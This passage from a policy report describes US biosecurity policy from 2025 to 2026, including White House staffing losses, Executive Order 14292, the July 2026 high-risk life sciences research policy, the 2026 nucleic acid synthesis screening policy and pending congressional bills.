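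The cuts are harder to defend, because the case for the NSC depends on its having staff to do the work. Parker, whom Panjabi had in mind, left four months later. Officials told STAT that the biosecurity directorate was not functioning, regardless of its place on the organizational chart. The White House also brought in Brenner during several outbreaks, which suggests that the three councils needed help.

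### Effects on biosecurity policy

The best evidence on biosecurity comes from the Washington Post report of August 2026. Three former officials told the newspaper that, at times, nobody in the White House had worked solely on biosecurity. Two said that the administration had also shut an NSC unit for health security. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which published the report, the White House relied on a small, changing group that included:

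- a junior fellow without a security clearance
- a part-time worker from the research organization RAND
- two CIA employees with little expertise in the field
- a doctor from the Air Force who had previously advised the White House medical office

These losses coincided with policy delays. Trump had ordered a replacement for the 2024 Framework by August 2025, but the 2026 Screening Policy did not appear until 5 November 2026. One former official told NOTUS that biosecurity policies were late because the people responsible for them "at NSC and OSTP keep turning over". This is the most direct claim that staffing caused the delays, and the official did not blame the vacancy at OPPR.

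Other explanations are possible. In early 2025 the administration's AI policy focused mainly on removing barriers to development, and the Post reported that the administration began to accept more oversight only in the spring of 2026. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration was strengthening a Biden-era policy, which the official called inadequate and technically limited despite the staff devoted to it. The official did not address questions about the staffing changes.

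OPPR's absence may have made it harder for agencies to agree, since former officials say the office had helped complete interagency policies under Biden. No published document shows that its absence delayed any particular policy. The clearest effect was on the in silico research guidance due in April 2026, because OPPR had no staff to help write it.

The office also had little lasting AI expertise to lose. David Relman, the Stanford professor who advised it on biology and AI, served for six months on sabbatical in 2024, according to Stanford's *Preparing for the Next Pandemic*. In August 2026, he told the Post he was "getting very frustrated" about biosecurity.

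The White House was paying more attention to AI and biology by then. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, a person familiar with the meetings told the Post. Politico had reported a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health department official. The Post did not mention a role for OPPR in either effort, although the office had a leader again.

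## The policies that replaced the 2024 rules, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not cancel the two biosecurity policies of 2024, because OSTP had issued the Framework as a separate document and the dual use policy had a different legal basis. But it removed the presidential instruction for agencies to make the Framework a condition of their research grants.

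In April 2025, Texas A&M (2025) was still giving its researchers the Framework's definition of a sequence of concern, including the broader version planned for October 2026. A few weeks earlier, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) had asked the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the Framework. On 5 May, Trump instead ordered OSTP to revise or replace both 2024 policies, but he kept the idea of using research funding to control where scientists buy synthetic DNA.

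### Executive Order 14292

The White House's new order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), is mainly about dangerous gain-of-function research and does not mention AI. It defines this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. To meet the definition, the research must also seek or achieve at least one of seven results, such as resistance to treatment, a different range of hosts or the re-creation of an extinct pathogen.

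OSTP had to write guidance for an immediate pause. Agencies would stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. They would also suspend such research elsewhere, at least until the new policy was ready. An agency that made an exception had to report it to OSTP. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued notices on 7 May and 18 June about carrying out the order, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

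The order also set three longer deadlines, and OSTP missed the first two by many months:

| Deadline | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (3 August 2025) | Revise or replace the 2024 Framework | The White House issued the 2026 Screening Policy on 5 November 2026 |
| 120 days (2 September 2025) | Revise or replace the 2024 dual use policy | OSTP approved a new policy on 20 July 2026 |
| 180 days (1 November 2025) | Develop a strategy for research without federal funding, and propose any legislation needed | In July 2026 the government still planned for a working group to explore the options |

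OSTP's director led all three tasks, in coordination with the National Security Advisor. The White House budget office and the President's domestic policy assistant also had a role in the third. The order does not name OPPR. OSTP could have consulted OPPR as another "relevant" agency, but the office had almost no staff by then and none after June.

To enforce the new rules, agencies had to add terms to every life sciences grant and contract. Recipients would agree that their compliance affects whether the government pays them, which would expose them to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A recipient that violated the rules could lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The government could also hold an institution responsible for a violation by one of its researchers.

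In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, welcomed some of the measures but warned that the order also threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats. The order came a day before the 2024 dual use policy was due to take effect, and universities had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

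The delays, which one former official blamed on staff turnover at the NSC and OSTP, left DNA purchasing rules unclear. The order directed agencies to ensure that scientists bought from suppliers that followed the "updated Framework", but it did not exist for another 18 months. ASPR added a notice to its page on the old Framework saying that agencies would revise or replace it.

### The AI Action Plan

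The administration connected biosecurity with AI again in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is largely about speeding up AI development, but it also warns that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. Its biosecurity section recommends three measures:

- Require institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers and synthesis tools that have robust screening and customer checks, and enforce the requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestations.
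- Have OSTP bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data, so that they can identify potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.
- Have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the AI Safety Institute is now called, work with security agencies and researchers on tests of AI models for national security risks.

The first measure largely repeats Executive Order 14292, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* points out. The second addresses suppliers' inability to see what a customer has ordered from other companies, a problem the 2024 Framework had not fully solved. The center proposed that a third party run a shared database, so that suppliers could not inspect each other's orders. Congress would probably have to fund it.

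On the third measure, Hopkins urged CAISI to focus on AI abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Dozens of expensive tests for smaller dangers would be hard to sustain, and leading AI companies already run many tests of their own. Hopkins also wanted CAISI to offer tests for a very small number of specialized biological models.

The plan's biosecurity section gives no task to OPPR, which by then had no staff.

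### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The policy that replaced the 2024 dual use policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. ASPR's page of the same name gives that as the day OSTP approved it. The administration released the policy to the public on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

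The policy divides the research it covers into four groups:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after a review to make sure that it does not meet the definition |
| Research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
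| Other potentially threatening research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

The new policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research somewhat more broadly than the executive order does. Its definition includes harm to animals and plants, research with a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven results even if nobody intends it, and the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The new policy bans the most dangerous category of research, whereas the 2024 policy weighed the benefits of risky research against its dangers. But under a footnote, reviewers should weigh the possible benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, so the ban may not be absolute.

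Suppose a university scientist wants a federal grant to study why a virus infects some animals and not others, in experiments that could widen its range of hosts. The scientist declares this risk in writing. The scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university then make a first assessment of the risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The plan cannot simply describe how to do such research safely.

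A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides. In a declared emergency or for critical national security research, the review should take no more than 30 days. If the experiments later seem to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

The policy calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer. It is independent of the scientist and the university but less clearly independent of the government, because the funding agencies set it up and officials may serve on it. Members must have no conflicts of interest.

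The Trump administration had criticized the 2024 policies for relying on self-reporting. The new process still begins with scientists judging their own projects, but the review body may audit up to a quarter of their declarations that a project raises no concern. Agencies must also look for projects that scientists failed to identify. The audits are optional, so their value depends on how many the body carries out.

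### Computational research and AI

The policy exempts purely computational, or in silico, research. Scientists with federal funding may build AI models for biology and use them to design new forms of biological agents. The exemption does not apply if the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. It also ends when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a biological agent in a way that meets the policy's definitions, even if the design came from a computer.

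This puts the main control at the step from design to laboratory work, which the National Academies also saw as an important checkpoint. But a scientist could publish a dangerous design, or a model that produces such designs, without the review that laboratory work would need. The 2024 dual use policy encouraged institutions to oversee some of this research voluntarily, but the 2026 policy does not.

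Under the new high-risk life sciences policy, OSTP will bring agencies together in a group that monitors developments in AI and biology, including in silico research. Monitoring is the only task the policy gives the group, although Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as a new oversight body. The policy sets no deadline for the group to start, does not list its members and does not require it to publish anything.

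The policy does not mention OPPR, though OPPR could join the group if OSTP invites it. Agencies will send their yearly reports to the National Security Advisor, OSTP and the budget office. OPPR, which was a recipient under the 2024 policy, is no longer one. The Executive Office of the President, which includes OPPR, leads coordination of agencies' plans, but the policy does not specify which of its offices will do this.

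### Reactions to the research policy

Scientists had mixed reactions. Even some supporters of tighter rules feared that vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government would fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). ASPR, by contrast, presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

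Much of the disagreement comes from how the policy decides what to cover. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy replaces a system built around a limited list of pathogens with one based on the potential consequences of research. A dangerous experiment cannot escape review just because its pathogen is missing from a list, but a list is easier to apply. The harms that count range from a surge in hospital admissions to losses in trade, and scientists must now judge whether experts would expect such a result with "non-trivial likelihood", so two careful committees could reach different answers about the same project.

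Agency guidance may settle some of these questions. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees and train researchers. The pause under Executive Order 14292 continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system is in place.

### The 2026 Screening Policy

The White House issued the 2026 Screening Policy on 5 November 2026. According to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an explainer by the compliance training company CITI Program, it replaces the 2024 Framework and, once fully in force, parts of the health department's 2023 guidance. The main change is that the government will check whether screening works instead of relying mostly on suppliers' statements.

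| | 2024 Framework | 2026 Screening Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must use approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same recipients, and organizations to which they pass the funding |
| How suppliers qualify | They attest that they follow the Framework | They meet federal requirements and appear on a public list of "Adherent Suppliers" |
| Screening system | The supplier's choice | A screener that NIST has verified |
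| Length screened | Every stretch of 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned from October 2026 | Orders of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturers check customers and track legitimate use | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
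| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Penalties | Left to agencies' funding terms | Possible loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and liability under the False Claims Act |
| Start | Purchasing rule planned for April 2025 | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |

NIST has the largest role. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the agency will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The Department of Health and Human Services will keep the public list of approved suppliers with the Department of Agriculture. Neither NTI nor CITI Program mentions a role for OPPR.

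For most researchers, the change will be small. A university scientist will order from a supplier on the government's list. The supplier will check the scientist's identity and send the sequence to a verified screener, which may belong to another company. If the screener flags the order, the screener will report it to federal authorities such as the FBI. A benchtop synthesizer in the scientist's laboratory will need the same approval before it starts synthesis.

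Biosecurity experts generally welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make synthetic DNA harder to misuse.

Part of the improvement only restores OSTP's earlier plan to screen at 50 nucleotides, and the new policy will not take full effect until a year after that plan's start date.

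### What the screening policy leaves out

The new policy, like the 2024 Framework, binds only recipients of federal funding, so private buyers are still the largest gap. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), published nine months before the policy, reports an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

The policy was meant to reach some of these orders indirectly. The text encourages agencies to carry it out in a way that promotes "its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", and a supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. Esvelt hopes this will happen. But NTI points out that nothing requires it, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Someone avoiding scrutiny would look for those suppliers.

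Benchtop synthesizers already in laboratories are another gap. The new controls apply only to newly made machines, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but does not require them to. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that they know of nobody who works full time on securing these machines.

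Short or divided orders also remain a concern because one supplier may see only part of what a customer is buying. Esvelt raised this concern about the 50-nucleotide limit. Monrad and colleagues want screening to cover ever shorter sequences and warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers update them. The data sharing proposed in the AI Action Plan could help with divided orders, but only if most suppliers take part.

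Endy doubts that NIST will have enough money for so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and every other part of the system depends on them because suppliers cannot qualify without verified screeners. NIST already ran a program on the security of synthetic nucleic acids, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes its benchmarks as maturing. This earlier work reduces the technical problem more than the financial one.

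Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins had argued before its release that American rules could still spread, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers. This is plausible for companies that want federally funded business, but other companies would have no such reason to change.

Gronvall thinks screening is only one defense and that the government should spend more on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Congress created OPPR to coordinate much of that work.

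### The open letter and the bills in Congress

Only Congress can fully close the gap for private buyers. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Jon Ossoff asked OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis and what further legal authority it needed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In its research policy, approved the following month, the administration acknowledges that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research outside federal funding would require new legislation.

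Leaders of the AI and DNA synthesis industries also want Congress to act. In an open letter published on 3 June, they and other signatories called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and mandatory record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organize the letter, lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. According to Nextgov, the signatories warned that AI could "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

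Both industries have commercial reasons to support a law. DNA companies that screen compete with others that avoid the cost, and a universal rule would remove that disadvantage. Screening gives AI companies an additional safeguard that another industry operates. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, though these interests do not make the proposal wrong.

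Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening requirements beyond federally funded buyers. On 12 November 2026, NTI urged their sponsors to combine them into one bill covering every DNA supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers. The Department of Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including on sequences designed with AI.

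Neither bill had become law by then. NTI hopes for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills expire if they have not passed by the end of the current Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Until Congress acts, the requirement to use approved suppliers rests on executive policy, which a later President could change as Trump changed the 2024 rules.
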